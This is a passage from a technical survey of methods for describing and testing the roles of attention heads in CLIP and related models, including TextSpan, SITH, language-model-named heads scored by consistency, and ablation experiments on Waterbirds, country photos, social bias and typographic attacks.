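If a component's output varies a great deal with shape and only slightly with texture, a map trained without the penalty could shrink the shape direction and stretch the texture direction. TextSpan would then wrongly describe the component as one for texture. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that each map must be an orthogonal transformation times a constant if the maps are to keep longer vectors longer than shorter ones, both within a component and between components.

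DeiT allows a direct check of the mapping into CLIP's space, because its classifier has a vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on those vectors to get the ten classes that best describe each component. They then mapped the component into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again on CLIP's vectors for the class names. The two lists shared 18.5% of their entries on average. Without the orthogonality penalty the overlap was 15.5%, and with one map for all components it was 8%. Two random lists would share about 1%, so the mapping preserves some information about which classes describe a component, though most entries still differ.

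Some of the errors still fit the component's theme. For a component whose own classes were mostly furniture and rooms, the mapped list wrongly included "filing cabinet" and "bookstore". It also included "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier", which don't fit at all. The general theme of a mapped list is more reliable than any single entry.

Four of the five models, all trained on ImageNet, also spread their features differently from CLIP. When Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out layers one after another from the end, accuracy in these four declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were averaged out. It collapsed after a few layers in CLIP and in DINOv2, the fifth model. In the four ImageNet models, many components encode the same feature, and in the larger ones a single component may respond weakly to everything. Assigning each component a role makes little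 sense there, so the researchers score every pair of component and feature. For the feature "pattern", they encode texts such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern" and measure how closely the component's contribution follows the whole image vector within the space those texts span.

One of their demonstrations hardly relies on the mapping into CLIP's space. They used the scores to select components but compared the images in the model's own space. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved other bags of similar glossy material. The specialisation is therefore in the model itself and not an artefact of the mapping.

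### Choosing a method

TextSpan suits questions about what whole heads do on a particular set of images. Its descriptions are easy to read, and anyone can replace the pool of candidate sentences. Replacing it would be the first step for medical scans or satellite images, because sentences written for everyday photos rarely fit them. Running TextSpan with at least two pools is useful, because a description that disappears when the wording changes was probably a poor one.

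SITH is the better choice when no suitable images exist, when the concept of interest is rare or unsafe, or when someone wants to compare two versions of a model. It also allows finer edits because its units are smaller, and switching off individual background directions disturbs a head less than removing the whole head. However, it produces 4,096 lists to read instead of 64, and the short ConceptNet phrases in them can take some effort to interpret.

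CompAlign is the only one of the three that applies to a model without a text encoder, and its output is safer to use as a ranking of components than as a set of labels. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* covers CLIP models with the older ResNet encoder, comparing text with each pairing of a neuron and a head.

Researchers can use both TextSpan and SITH on an ordinary CLIP vision transformer. When the two agree on a head, as they do on the seasons head, the description doesn't depend on a single text pool or set of images. Heads on which they disagree, such as head 11 of layer 23, deserve a closer look before anyone labels them or concludes that no label fits.

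## Naming each head's role with a language model

Gandelsman and colleagues named roles by reading TextSpan's lists for the 64 late heads of ViT-L. Doing this for several models takes much longer, and two readers may well choose different words for the same head. Because the task involves only short pieces of text, a language model can do it instead.

### Naming from five examples

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to name the heads' roles. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models, which together have 320 heads, and named five heads by hand. They then gave ChatGPT the TextSpan lists for those five heads, along with their names, and prompted it to name the rest. This is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

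ChatGPT names each head from its top five sentences, without any images. It returns a name even when the sentences share no theme. Nearly all the names are single words, such as "Locations" or "Colors", probably because the five examples it was given had that form.

### The Concept Consistency Score

A bare name gives no sign of whether the list behind it was coherent. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, therefore measured how well each name covers its sentences. They define the Concept Consistency Score (CCS) of a head h as

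CCS(h) = 1[T₁ fits C] + 1[T₂ fits C] + … + 1[T₅ fits C]

where T₁ to T₅ are the head's top five sentences and C is the name from ChatGPT. Each bracket counts as 1 if three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) all judge that the sentence fits the name, and as 0 if any of them disagrees. The score therefore runs from 0 to 5. Madasu and colleagues call 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low.

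In the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, head 5 of layer 23 is named "Nature". Its sentences mention tree branches, flowing water, a meadow, a smoky plume and spring blossom. The judges accepted all five, so the head scores 5. The plume is debatable, since smoke can also come from a factory.

ChatGPT named head 6 of layer 21 in the same model "Professions". The head's sentences mention Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer and a leg. Only the animal trainer clearly fits the name, and ChatGPT seems to have based it on that one sentence. The head is in the low group. In Gandelsman and colleagues' list for this head, the fifth sentence is about a countryside sunrise instead of a leg, which suggests that the lower-ranked sentences can change between runs of TextSpan.

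The judges compare the word with the five sentences without seeing which images the head responds to, so a score of 5 means only that the word fits all five. Whether it also describes the head depends on how well TextSpan chose the sentences and how much of the head's output they account for. The score also doesn't show whether CLIP relies on the head for the named property, which Madasu and colleagues studied by removing heads.

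A low score is also hard to interpret, because ChatGPT may have picked a poor name for a good list, or the list may be mixed only because the pool has a gap. Such a gap may be why head 11 of layer 23, which SITH described with letters, did not get the full score.

### Scores for six models

Madasu and colleagues report the fraction of heads at each score. The table converts these fractions into head counts. DataComp is another public collection of web images and captions.

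| Model | Training data | Heads | Score 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 48 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 48 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 22.9% |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 48 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 20.8% |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION | 48 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 27.1% |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 64 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 25.0% |
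| ViT-L-14 | LAION | 64 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 19 | 21 | 32.8% |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models with richer training data learn more concept-specific heads. The last column supports this. The share of full scores rises with size among OpenAI's models, and at each size the model trained on public data has a larger share than OpenAI's.

The pattern is less consistent in the rest of the table. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 has more full scores than its smaller models but also many more low ones, and its average score is 3.1, against 3.3 for ViT-B-32 and 3.4 for ViT-B-16. Each row also covers only one trained model, and a gap of six percentage points between two small models is a difference of three heads. The sentences seem to come from the pool that Gandelsman and colleagues developed while studying OpenCLIP models, which could give the LAION models a slight advantage.

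### How far people agree with the judges

To check the language models' verdicts, one of the paper's authors rated 100 sentences from three of the models for how well they fit their names. Madasu and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If a person and the judges agreed on 91 sentences out of 100, and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa would be 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82. The actual values were 0.821, 0.813 and 0.827, which count as very strong agreement.

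However, the rater was one of the method's authors, and a single rater can't show how much raters disagree. The three models also didn't include the LAION ViT-L-14, which has the highest scores.

An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), used GPT-4o as the only judge. One author rated 50 sentences, and kappa was between 0.676 and 0.758. The later version reports higher agreement, but its distribution of scores for the six models is identical to the earlier one. It also requires Gemini and Claude to agree with GPT-4o, which can lower a score but not raise it. Either Gemini and Claude accepted every sentence that GPT-4o had accepted among the 1,600, or the later table still shows only GPT-4o's verdicts.

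In the 2024 paper, Madasu and colleagues judged by hand whether each head's sentences fitted its name. They defined the *association score* as the share of heads with at least three fitting sentences. The comparable 2025 figure is the share of heads with a CCS of 3 or more.

| Model | At least three sentences fit, judged by hand (2024) | At least three fit, judged by language models (2025) |
|---|---|---|
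| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 43.7% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 14.5% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 35.4% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 16.6% | 77.1% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 45.3% | 65.6% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 56.2% | 84.4% |

ChatGPT's names changed somewhat between the two papers, so comparing the papers' results doesn't test the judges alone. But the procedure was otherwise much the same. A 60-point gap for one model is hard to reconcile with a kappa above 0.8, so the percentages in the CCS table are probably too high.

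Both columns also make the finding about training data less clear. With a threshold of three sentences, OpenAI's two small models do better than the small models trained on public data, and the order reverses only at the Large size. The LAION ViT-L-14's first place is the only result that holds on every measure.

A more demanding check would ask people to write the names themselves, so that they couldn't simply approve a vague one. *CFM* (2026), which uses CLIP to name sparse autoencoder features, had human annotators label each concept in one or two words. It then used SBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, to measure how close these labels were to the automatic names. They were significantly closer than a random baseline, though that is an easy standard to meet.

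### Names by hand and by machine

Both Gandelsman and colleagues and ChatGPT named some of the same heads in the LAION ViT-L-14. The table shows five of these heads, followed by three that Gandelsman and colleagues left out of their table of selected roles. All eight have a CCS of 5.

| Head | Top five sentences, shortened | Name by hand | Name by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | arch; triangle; oval; rectangle; sphere | Shapes | Shapes |
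| Layer 22, head 3 | legs; jacket; helmet; scarf; table | Objects | Objects |
| Layer 22, head 6 | wildlife; soaring birds; dogs; dragonfly; cats | Animals | Animals |
| Layer 22, head 8 | the letters V, F, D, T and X | Letters | Letters |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul | Geo-locations | Locations |
| Layer 22, head 5 | harmonious colours; cheeks; vitality; captivating scenes; dramatic light and shade | – | Visual |
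| Layer 21, head 5 | inquisitive face; typographic patterns; big object; reflective landscape; burst of motion | – | Descriptive |
| Layer 23, head 9 | cathedral; reptile; seagull; clover; space exploration | – | Descriptive |

The names in the first four rows match exactly. These are easy cases, and some may have been among the five examples in ChatGPT's prompt. Even matching names can be imprecise. Both the people and ChatGPT named the third head of layer 22 "Objects", although four of its five sentences are about legs or clothing. In the fifth row, ChatGPT's "Locations" drops the distinction between parts of the world and kinds of setting.

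The last three rows show a flaw in the score. Any sentence about a picture is descriptive, so the name "Descriptive" fits whatever TextSpan returns and gets a full score, as does "Visual". In this model, four of the 21 heads with a full score are named "Visual", "Descriptive" or "Descriptions". If these four are not counted as full scores, the share of heads with a full score falls from 32.8% to 26.6%. Across all six models, these three names account for 13 of the 79 full scores.

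ChatGPT gave other mixed lists names such as "Diverse", "Varied" or "Diversity". The judges rejected these names because no single sentence is diverse. Such names account for 17 of the 36 low-scoring heads. For example, head 1 of layer 23 has sentences about a retro diner, an athlete, a bioreactor, retro gaming and an antique. The list for head 9 in the same layer is about as mixed, but ChatGPT called head 1 "Diverse" and head 9 "Descriptive", so head 1 scored at most 1 and head 9 scored 5.

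Three heads that Gandelsman and colleagues gave clear roles (colours, counting and locations) missed the full score. Anyone using CCS to find specialised heads should therefore read the names as well as the scores. Simply testing each name on other heads' sentences too would help separate a specific name like "Letters", which would fit few of them, from a catch-all like "Descriptive", which would fit nearly all. MILAN's formula penalises catch-all descriptions, but CCS does not.

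### Heads that share a name

The 2024 paper also reports an *entanglement score*, which is the average frequency with which heads share a label. It is zero when every head has a different label. The two ViT-L-14 models scored 0.343 and 0.359, and the four smaller models scored between 0.437 and 0.541. Madasu and colleagues take this as a sign that roles are easier to tell apart in larger models.

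The entanglement score depends heavily on how broad the names are. In the 2025 lists, at least ten of the 64 heads in the LAION ViT-L-14 are named "Locations". If ChatGPT had used separate names for countries, landscapes and interiors, the score would have been lower without any change in the model.

Shared names do have a practical use. CLIP-InterpreT, an application that the 2024 paper introduced, pools the outputs of all heads with the same name and finds the ImageNet pictures most similar to an uploaded one in that respect. For a photo of a tiger, the "colors" heads of a ViT-B-32 returned pictures with orange, black and green in them. The application's other four analyses are narrower:

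- finding the images most similar to a given image according to one head
- finding the images that best match a text according to one head
- marking the regions of an image that match a text according to one head
- contrasting the regions that match two different texts, such as "tornado" and "thunderstorm"

These analyses let a user compare a head's name with pictures. Given a photo of pandas, head 5 of layer 10 in OpenAI's ViT-B-16, then named "animals", returned other animals. In the 2025 lists this head has the vaguer name "Subjects", although it scores 5. The name of head 8 of layer 11 changed from "environment" to "Effects". The model was the same both times, so a name from a single run is provisional. Name changes especially affect the pooled search, because a renamed head drops out of its group.

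### Measuring specialisation without a name

In *DeAR*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) do not ask a language model to name each head's role. They wanted to adapt CLIP to new tasks using a few labelled pictures without harming its existing strengths, so they needed to know which heads are specialists. They studied the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-B-16.

Their method starts with TextSpan's phrases for every head. SBERT turns each phrase into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups phrases with similar vectors without a preset number of groups. This produced 12 concepts, including location, text, object, animal, photographic style and emotion. Ma and colleagues then assign each of a head's phrases to the nearest concept and compute the head's *Concept Entropy*:

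H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the fraction of the head's phrases that belong to concept j. If all the phrases belong to one concept, H is 0. If four in five belong to one concept and the rest to another, H is 0.72. An even spread over four concepts gives 2. Ma and colleagues call heads with low entropy attribute heads, those with high entropy generalization heads, and those in between mixed heads. Of the 12 concepts, they kept colour, shape, texture, object and location as the core attributes for adapting the model.

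Ma and colleagues' results partly agree with ChatGPT's names for what appears to be the same model. They find that three heads in the last layer specialise in location, objects and colour, and ChatGPT gave these heads the same roles with full scores. A head in the layer before has phrases about embroidery, carving, woven baskets and calligraphy. Ma and colleagues call it a texture head, while ChatGPT calls it "Artwork". Both names are reasonable, and the list of phrases isn't enough to decide which is better.

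Concept Entropy avoids the problem with "Descriptive", because a list about a cathedral, a seagull and space travel should be spread over several concepts regardless of its label. But it depends on SBERT similarity scores, which may reflect shared wording such as "Photo taken in" as well as meaning. It also assigns a phrase that fits none of the concepts to the nearest one. The term "generalization head" may be misleading too, since a list may be mixed only because the pool lacks phrases that fit the head's role.

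Ma and colleagues tested the roles indirectly by adding trainable tokens for the five core attributes to the model. Each attribute head could use only the token for its own attribute, mixed heads could use all the added tokens, and generalization heads could use none. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy was 85.9% on the classes used in training and 79.7% on new ones. Letting every head use all the added tokens reduced accuracy on new classes to 77.0%, and blocking every head from using them reduced accuracy on the training classes to 81.3%. Treating heads differently therefore helped, but the comparison didn't include a version with the roles shuffled at random among the heads, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from assigning them correctly.

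Liu and colleagues sort heads without descriptions into *lexical* heads, which respond to the shapes of printed words, and *semantic* heads, which respond to what a picture shows. They use two measures. The first, the Clarity Score, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images associated with a concept inside a head. Pictures that share only a printed word tend to look different from each other, so a low score suggests a lexical concept. The second compares how much extra attention to the text in an image strengthens the concept with how much extra attention elsewhere does. This method finds only two broad types of head, but it doesn't depend on a pool of sentences or on ChatGPT's choice of words.

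## Removing heads to test their described roles

A name such as "Locations" is a claim about what a head does, and researchers can test it by removing the head. If the head supplies information about place, removing it should make CLIP worse at tasks that need this information, such as guessing which country a photo is from, but have little effect on tasks that don't, such as telling cats from dogs. Where place is a spurious cue, removing the head should make CLIP more accurate.

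The prediction that removing a head will leave accuracy on other tasks intact is as important as the prediction that it will lower accuracy on tasks related to the head's described role. Removing any important head will probably lower accuracy on some task, so a drop on one task shows that the head is important but not what its role is.

### What a fair test needs

The simplest control is to remove randomly chosen heads instead. The random set should have the same number of heads, since removing more heads usually does more harm, and they should come from the same layers. Several draws are better than one, because a single draw may include an important head. A stricter control removes heads with an unrelated role, because many random heads may do very little. For example, removing a colour head, which is also specialised, should not impair the model's ability to guess countries.

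The method of removal also affects the result. Suppose a head, averaged over all images, adds 0.02 more to the score for "waterbird" than to the score for "landbird". Zero-ablation removes this constant, which shifts every image slightly towards "landbird". Mean-ablation avoids this shift, but the average depends on the images used to compute it.

Researchers must also decide whether removing a head should affect later layers. Subtracting the head's direct contribution from the final sum leaves the later layers' inputs unchanged. Switching the head off while the model runs changes those inputs too, so the result combines the head's direct and indirect effects.

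### The Waterbirds test

The Waterbirds dataset places photographed waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background, so they mistake landbirds on water for waterbirds and waterbirds on land for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies least accurately, so a model that relies on the background scores badly.

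Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions, marked every head that seemed to deal with parts of the world or kinds of setting, and removed those heads' direct contributions without further training. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
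| Ten random heads removed, best of five draws | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2% in ViT-L and by about seven points in the other two models. In all three models, removing the location heads did better than the best of five random draws, which is a harder comparison than their average. But each random draw had ten heads, and the number of location heads may not have been ten. The paper's main text describes mean-ablation, while an appendix caption describes zeroing, so it isn't certain which produced these figures.

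The gain in ViT-H is smaller than the one in ViT-L, but it looks less disappointing in the results for the separate groups before and after removal.

| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 96.1 → 94.3 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 |
| ViT-L-14 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 |
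| ViT-H-14 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 |

If the removed heads carry information about the background, the background should make less difference without them, and it does. In ViT-H, the accuracy gap between landbirds on land and landbirds on water shrank from 25 points to 10, and the gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shrank from 33 to 19. Accuracy for the worst group stayed low mainly because this model misses many waterbirds on either background. Accuracy for waterbirds on water fell by 7.5 points, but some loss is expected there because the water had been helping the model identify them.

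With ViT-H, accuracy rose for waterbirds on land. A general shift towards the answer "landbird" would have lowered it, so such a shift alone can't explain the results. The per-group figures therefore support the heads' described role in all three models, and the size of the gain in worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of how well the heads were described.

### Removing single directions

Gentile and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-L with SITH, removing single directions instead of whole heads. They used GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly the five concepts listed for each of the 4,096 directions related to background or location. For every direction rated 3 or higher, they set the singular value to zero, which stops the head from writing along that direction.

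| What was removed | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole location heads found with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Single directions found with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

They zeroed the location heads in this rerun, which may partly explain why removing those heads gave 68.0% here and 72.9% in the original test. Removing single directions did slightly better, which fits the idea that a location head also carries some useful information that is lost when the whole head is removed. The selection method also differed, though, since people picked the heads and a language model picked the directions. There were as many random directions as chosen ones, but their strength may have differed because singular values vary within a head.

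The same procedure worked much less well on unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to look for directions related to violence, sexual content and five other categories. They zeroed the strongly related directions and gave the moderately related ones a singular value of −1, which reverses them. In searches of a mixed collection of safe and unsafe material, the edited model put the matching safe caption for an unsafe image among its first ten results 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9% before the edit. For unsafe text queries, the figure rose from 29.3% to 29.5%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 62.3% for images and 46.3% for text.

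Directions with unsafe-sounding descriptions therefore do not fully explain how CLIP handles unsafe material. Text queries also pass through the text encoder, which the edit did not change, and earlier layers of the image encoder may encode the same content. Strengthening task-related directions also had small effects, raising accuracy from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft types and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures, while random changes slightly lowered both.

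### Pruning heads by their consistency score

Madasu and colleagues chose which heads to remove using the Concept Consistency Score, which counts how many of a head's five sentences fit its name. They zeroed the attention weights of all heads that scored 5 and, in a separate run, of all heads that scored 0 or 1. They conclude that high-scoring heads are critical and that removing low-scoring ones has a minimal effect.

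The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on two of their datasets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and Food-101 (101 kinds of dish). The head counts follow from the published distribution of scores.

| Model | Heads removed (high / low) | CIFAR-10 loss (high / low) | Food-101 loss (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 10.6 / 1.9 |
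| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 3.5 / 0.9 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 14.2 / 1.7 | 12.4 / 1.4 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 13 / 6 | 3.9 / 7.4 | 19.1 / 5.2 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 2.3 / 0.3 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 21 / 3 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 4.6 / 0.7 |

The results on Food-101 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, fit the conclusion in all six models. On CIFAR-10, removing the low-scoring heads lowers accuracy at least as much as removing the high-scoring ones in three of the six. The effect of removing low-scoring heads is also not always minimal. In the LAION ViT-B-16, removing six of them reduced accuracy on a dataset of pets from 65.8% to 49.8%. In both ViT-L models, removing either group of heads slightly raised accuracy on the same dataset.

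The high-scoring group is also larger in every model. In the LAION ViT-L-14, removing 21 high-scoring heads lowered accuracy on Food-101 by 4.6 points, and removing three low-scoring heads lowered it by 0.7, or about 0.2 points per head in both cases. This comparison is rough because losses from several heads don't add up exactly, but much of the contrast between the groups could come from the number of heads removed.

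Madasu and colleagues also ran a better control. They compared removing the high-scoring heads with removing the same number of heads drawn at random from the rest, averaged over five draws. Removing the high-scoring heads reduced performance more on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, and in searches for videos that match a text. This is reasonable evidence that high-scoring heads matter more than the average head, but weak evidence about their roles. A head can be important for Food-101 without doing what its name implies, and some of the high-scoring heads have names as vague as "Descriptive".

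### Location heads and photographs of countries

In another experiment in the same paper, Madasu and colleagues did test roles. They used Country-211, a dataset of photographs from 211 countries, where the task is to name the country. Removing the high-scoring location heads from OpenAI's ViT-B-16 lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%. Removing all ten high-scoring heads lowered it to 10.72%, so the location heads account for most of the loss.

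For this model, the published list of high-scoring heads contains only one head named "Locations", head 6 of layer 11, and two named "Settings". Even if the experiment removed all three, more than a third of the model's ability to name countries depends on a few of its 144 heads. Removing heads with unrelated roles, such as animals, had little effect. This is the paper's clearest support for a name that ChatGPT gave to a head.

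The matching experiment for objects is less convincing. Removing the object heads from a ViT-B-32 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 86.02%, compared with 87.02% without the location heads and 87.22% without the colour heads. Removing the object heads lowered accuracy the most, as predicted, but only by about a point more than removing the others. In both ViT-B-32 models, more high-scoring heads are named "Objects" than "Locations" or "Colors", so the object condition probably removed more heads. The starting accuracy of 87.6% also doesn't match the 75.7% and 72.1% that the paper reports elsewhere for its two ViT-B-32 models on this dataset, which makes the small differences harder to trust.

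### Heads and social bias

Madasu and colleagues also argue that the high-scoring heads amplify social bias. They gave CLIP neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and looked at the race and gender of the people in the best-matching images. Their measure, MaxSkew, is higher when one group is more over-represented.

On FairFace, a dataset of faces, removing the high-scoring heads lowered MaxSkew in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest drop was for race in OpenAI's ViT-B-16, from 64.61 to 55.55, but in half of the comparisons the drop was less than two points. MaxSkew for race rose from 59.28 to 59.75 in OpenAI's ViT-L-14, so the paper's statement that bias fell in all models is not quite right. On SocialCounterFactuals, a second dataset, MaxSkew for gender fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in its ViT-B-16.

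The published comparison doesn't test removing random or low-scoring heads, so it can't show that the high-scoring heads, rather than others, carry the bias. A damaged model may also look less biased because it has become worse at connecting faces with occupations and picks them more evenly. Ruling this out would require removing random heads until accuracy fell by the same amount, then measuring the bias again.

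### Reversing heads in models that write text

Research on models that generate text has used more careful controls. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) started with a property and looked for the heads related to it. They listed words for the property, such as the names of countries, and took the directions that represent those words in the model's output layer. They then used a method related to TextSpan to measure how much of the variation in each head's output these directions could explain, and ranked the heads by the result.

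They multiplied the output of the top heads by −1, which reverses a head's contribution instead of removing it. For comparison, they drew ten random sets for each test, with the same number of heads from the same layers and none of the selected heads. In Mistral-7B, a language model with about a thousand heads, reversing eight was enough to noticeably worsen its answers to quiz questions about countries. Its answers to other questions declined more slowly, and reversing random heads made no significant difference.

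They also selected heads with the logit lens, a simpler method that reads a head's output directly as scores for words. Reversing those heads harmed performance equally on questions about countries and on other questions. The other questions were needed to tell the two selections apart, since both would have looked like country heads in a test on country questions alone.

Basile and colleagues ran similar tests on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which answers questions about images, by reversing heads in its language model. Reversing 32 heads selected for digit names left the model with 12% of its original accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99% when they reversed random heads. Reversing heads selected for digits also made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

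Reversing eight colour heads reduced the number of colour words in image captions to 27% of the original. The captions kept 96% of their original score on a standard measure of agreement with human captions. With 16 heads reversed, the model's caption for a photo of a dachshund in a pink sweater mentioned the sweater but not its colour. Multiplying the output of 32 colour heads by 5 more than doubled the number of colour words.

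The researchers chose heads that write colour words and then counted colour words, so the result concerns what the model writes, and the model may still register that the sweater is pink. Reversing a head is also a stronger intervention than removing it, because reversal pushes the model away from a word it might still have produced without the head.

### Heads whose removal improves CLIP

A rise in accuracy is harder to interpret than a fall, because some heads seem to reduce accuracy whatever their role. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP in turn, cutting the head's attention to the image patches to a tenth and rescaling the weights so that they still added up to 1. Suppressing the one head whose suppression helped most raised average recall in image search from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing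 all the individually harmful heads together raised it to 82.5%.

They then searched for the best combination with two methods, one that evolves sets of heads over many generations and one that learns a separate setting for each head. Both needed only 1,000 image-text pairs, and the useful combinations typically suppressed 30% to 40% of all heads. The largest gain was 11.1 points, on caption retrieval with the largest Chinese-language model. Gains on the English-language OpenCLIP models were mostly between one and three points.

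None of this relied on descriptions, so when removing a head with a named role raises accuracy, the name may have nothing to do with the gain. In the Waterbirds test, for example, the best of the random draws raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy by ten points. The evidence for the location heads' role is that removing them produced a larger gain, along with the pattern of that gain across the four groups.

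When Lin and colleagues suppressed the heads they had chosen, average accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 74.8% to about 77.5% for natural pictures but fell from 17.1% to about 14.5% for pictures of code, calculations and text for translation. The researchers attributed the fall to differences between these pictures and the photographs used to choose the heads, and to tasks that CLIP was never trained for. A head can evidently be harmful on one kind of image and helpful on another, so a test of its role needs more than one task.

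### Heads that read text in images

Printed words allow an especially well-controlled test, because a researcher can add a word to a picture without changing anything else. In a typographic attack, writing "Goose" on a photo of a cat often makes CLIP classify it as a goose. If some heads specialise in recognising written words, removing them should make CLIP classify the photo as a cat again without reducing its accuracy on ordinary photos.

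Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, define their task in just this way. They look for the smallest set of components whose removal restores accuracy on attacked images while keeping the error on clean images below a limit. To find the heads, they draw random directions in the small space of each head's output and check which patches each direction depends on. For a direction u, the score of patch j is

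A_ij · (V_j − F_i)

where A_ij is the attention that token i gives to patch j, V_j is the strength of u in that patch, and F_i is the average strength over all tokens, weighted by attention. Suppose that a head divides its attention equally between a patch with the word, where the strength is 4, and a patch of fur, where it is 0. The average is 2, so the word scores 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 and the fur scores −1. Directions that give their highest scores to the written word mark the head as a reading head.

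Random directions work here because a head's output has few dimensions, so a modest number of draws has a good chance of including one that lines up with the written word. In the full residual stream, features from all the other heads would interfere, and the number of draws needed would grow rapidly.

The score is a gradient, which predicts the effect of a tiny change in attention, so confirming the heads' causal role still requires intervening on them. Liu and colleagues made the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads, which stops those heads from passing on information from the image patches. This improved classification of attacked images more than earlier defences did, including ones that required training. For vision-language models that use all the patch vectors, they instead set the heads' outputs to zero, and the models answered more questions correctly about pictures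 with misleading text.

Removing the heads that read text should also make the model worse at tasks where the user wants to know what the text says, such as reading signs and labels. That loss would be part of the evidence that these heads read text, and a reason not to remove them permanently.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Removing a head can make no difference even if the head has the role in its description. Several heads in ViT-L, for example, have lists made up of colours, and if one is removed the others may supply enough of the same information. The whole group therefore has to be removed, but its size isn't known in advance. When Basile and colleagues reversed eight heads selected for words of quantity, LLaVA-NeXT-7B still used 84% as many such words in its captions. With 16 heads reversed it used only 10% as many, so an experiment that stopped at eight would have suggested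 that these heads hardly mattered.

Madasu and colleagues suggest that such redundancy explains why removing high-scoring heads does less harm in ViT-L than in the smaller models. This is plausible, but they removed heads only from the last four layers, which make up a third of a Base model and a sixth of a Large one, so a larger share of the Large model stayed intact.

Later heads may also compensate for a removed head. Removing a colour head while the model runs changes the input to the next layer, where another head may write more of the missing information. Removing only the head's direct contribution prevents this, but the test then doesn't measure the head's effects through later layers. A head with a small direct effect could still determine where a later head attends. Running both kinds of removal on the same heads would help, because a large difference between the results would point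 to indirect effects or compensation.

Even a clear result may fit several descriptions of what a head does. In the Waterbirds test, Gandelsman and colleagues removed heads for parts of the world together with heads for kinds of setting, so the improvement could come from removing either group. The result would also fit if the removed heads respond to water, to greenery or to anything behind the main object. Distinguishing between these descriptions requires tasks for which they predict different results. For example, removing a head for kinds of setting should make CLIP worse at telling a beach from a forest, but barely affect how well it tells a Brazilian beach from a Thai one.

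## Generating hypotheses from the images that activate a component

A vision-language model doesn't need the prepared pool that TextSpan and SITH rely on, because it can write a hypothesis from the images to which a component responds most strongly. The procedure usually has six steps:

1. Run a large set of images through the subject model and reduce the component's response to each image to one number.
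2. Sort the images by that number.
3. Choose the images to show, usually a few from the top.
4. Mark the region of each image where the component is active.
5. Give the images to an explainer model and ask what the marked regions have in common.
6. Treat the answer as a hypothesis and test it on new images.

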